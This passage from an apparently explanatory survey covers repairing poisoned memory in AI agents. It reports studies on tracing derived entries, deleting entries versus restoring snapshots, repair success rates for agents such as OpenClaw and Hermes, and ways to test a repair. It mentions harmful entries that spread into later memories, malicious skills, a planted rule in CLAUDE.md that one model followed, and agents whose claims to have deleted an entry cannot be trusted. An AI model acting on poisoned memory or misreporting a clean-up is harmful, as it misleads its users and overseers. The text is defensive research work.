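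The amounts are uncertain because each of the 50 tasks was attempted only three times, so 1.7 points correspond to two or three attempts and 6.7 points to about ten. The result supports looking for derived entries but doesn't show how much performance this typically recovers. Shang and colleagues could identify the derived entries only because they had recorded which skills led to which, and they note that existing skill libraries don't keep such records.

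Deciding what counts as a descendant is also hard. Shang and colleagues include any skill that the agent wrote with the original in its context. By that definition, a rule in an automatically loaded file is an ancestor of everything the agent writes afterwards, including unrelated entries. Deleting them all would be thorough but would also destroy many good memories.

Lin and colleagues measured this loss in LinEra, a system that encrypts memories and makes everything derived from a deleted source unreadable. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the system summarised whole sessions at a time, but only 3.8% when it summarised four messages at a time.

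The loss also lowered the agent's score for answering questions about the conversations, from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with the shorter ones. These scores are from before the system rebuilt any memories from the remaining messages. Shorter summaries therefore make a later clean-up less destructive, but a developer has to choose their length before anyone finds a harmful entry.

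A system can hide derived entries instead of deleting them immediately. In Zep Agent Skills, another system in the survey, each part of a skill points to the runs that support it. If someone deletes one of those runs, the system hides the skill from search, so the agent can't use it until it has been repaired. The parts that don't depend on the deleted run remain available for the repair.

### Deleting entries or restoring a snapshot

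A clean-up that removes the harmful entry can damage the rest of the memory. Chen and colleagues tested this on 310 cases with the agents OpenClaw and Hermes, combining each agent with four memory systems and three models. Once a harmful entry was in memory, the agent received a neutral request that didn't name the entry or say what to delete. A repair counted as successful only if the harmful content was gone and every required good memory remained.

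On average, the agents removed or neutralised the harmful content in 86.3% of cases, preserved all the required good memories in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. About a third of the clean-ups that dealt with the harmful content therefore lost at least one good memory, which a test that checked only for removal would miss.

The table gives the share of successful repairs. "Native" is the agent's own memory, and Mem0-Graph is a version of Mem0 that links related entries.

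| Memory system | Agent | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MiniMax-M3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | OpenClaw | 46.3% | 70.2% | 87.5% |
| Native | Hermes | 37.1% | 47.3% | 51.2% |
| Mem0 | OpenClaw | 35.1% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| Mem0 | Hermes | 31.8% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Mem0-Graph | OpenClaw | 38.8% | 55.7% | 86.7% |
| Mem0-Graph | Hermes | 32.2% | 55.2% | 35.0% |
| A-MEM | OpenClaw | 87.6% | 89.4% | 93.3% |
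| A-MEM | Hermes | 21.2% | 48.9% | 24.0% |

With GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, OpenClaw repaired 93.3% of the cases and Hermes only 24.0%, so repair success depends on more than the model and the memory system. Chen and colleagues didn't isolate the cause of the gap. They ran each case once per configuration, and a language model judged most of the outcomes. This judge agreed with human reviewers on about 91% of a sample of 500 judgements, so small differences in the table mean little.

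Restoring the whole memory from a copy saved before the attack avoids having to identify each harmful entry. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a copy, or snapshot, every time the agent writes to memory. The user can choose a version by number or by description, for example by asking to undo the update about a trip. The system restores that version and discards all later ones.

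Choosing the version by description is unreliable. ChronoMem picked exactly the right version for 20.5% of requests on one benchmark and 33.4% on the other, according to the results tables (the paper's text gives 39.4% for the second). A user cleaning up after an attack should therefore find out when the harmful entry arrived and choose the version by number.

The restored memory helped the agent answer as if the later updates had never happened. With it, the agent scored 31–39% on the first benchmark, depending on the model, compared with 14–21% when the researchers gave the models the full history and told them to ignore the later part. This is some evidence against leaving a harmful entry in memory with a note to disregard it, although Su and colleagues tested ordinary updates, not attacks.

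Restoring a snapshot discards every good memory the agent has saved since the snapshot was taken. If an agent saves ten entries a day and the user finds a harmful one after 30 days, going back to the day before it arrived discards about 300 entries. Restoring makes most sense when the user finds the problem early or when the harmful entry has spread widely. If a false phone number has been in memory for six months without spreading, it is better to correct and trace it.

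Shang and colleagues argue that no clean-up can restore the agent's earlier performance. Their experiment supports this for deleting skills from the current collection, but they didn't test restoring an earlier collection. The agent solved 62.3% of the tasks with its third-round skills, compared with 56.7% after the most thorough deletion. Restoring a saved copy from the third round would have brought those skills back, but it would also have discarded 74 later skills, including any good ones.

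A compromise is to restore the snapshot, then check each later entry before adding it back. Lin and colleagues describe a more selective method, dependency-guided rollback repair, which traces how a faulty memory affected the agent's actions. It keeps whatever has independent support and repeats only the affected steps. This improved recovery and reduced the resources it needed, but some of the faults came back.

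Restoring must not undo legitimate deletions either. Lin and colleagues express this requirement as

L(rollback(M_t, t₀)) = P_t(L(M_t₀))

Here, M_t is the current memory, M_t₀ is the memory at an earlier time t₀, and L selects the part the agent can use. P_t applies all deletions and access rules currently in force. If a user deletes a medical note on Tuesday and restores Monday's snapshot on Friday, the note must stay deleted.

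The snapshot also has to come from before the attack. If harmful entries typically go unnoticed for two months, a system that keeps snapshots for only 30 days will usually have no clean one left. Restoring any snapshot won't undo messages and payments that have already gone out, so those have to be handled separately.

### Testing the repair

An agent's statement that it has deleted an entry is poor evidence that the entry is gone. Chen and colleagues compared the stored memories before and after each repair rather than relying on the agent's claims or delete commands. A user can make the same comparison with a text file or a database export.

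After repairing the memory, operators should test the agent with requests that would have triggered the harmful entry, using test accounts so that a failure does no damage. They should first try the same requests on an agent using a copy of the poisoned memory, because a request that doesn't trigger the entry there can't show that the repair worked.

A second comparison is useful when the agent could guess or look up the deleted information. AfterDeleteBench, which Lin and colleagues describe, compares an agent that saw the information and then deleted it with one that never saw it. If both give the same answer equally often, the answer probably doesn't come from memory that survived the deletion.

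A few clean results are weak evidence. If the harmful behaviour doesn't appear in n independent tests, the upper end of the 95% interval for its true rate is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

This gives 31% for 10 tests and 3.6% for 100, and it takes about 370 tests to reach 1%. The calculation applies only to the kinds of request tested. Most users won't run hundreds of tests for a card recommendation, but a company might for an agent that makes payments.

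The tests should include every model that may use the memory. In the study by Gadgil and colleagues, someone who tested only Opus 4.7 would have found no sign of the key rule in the agent's code. The rule was still in CLAUDE.md, however, and Haiku 4.5 followed it in 80% of single sessions. The tester should also give the agent ordinary tasks that depend on its good memories, to see what the clean-up has damaged.

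Finally, the user has to block the route the content came through. An agent that reads the same web page every week can save the same false fact again, and a malicious skill left installed can restore deleted lines. Repeating the tests after the agent's next few scheduled runs can show whether the content has come back.
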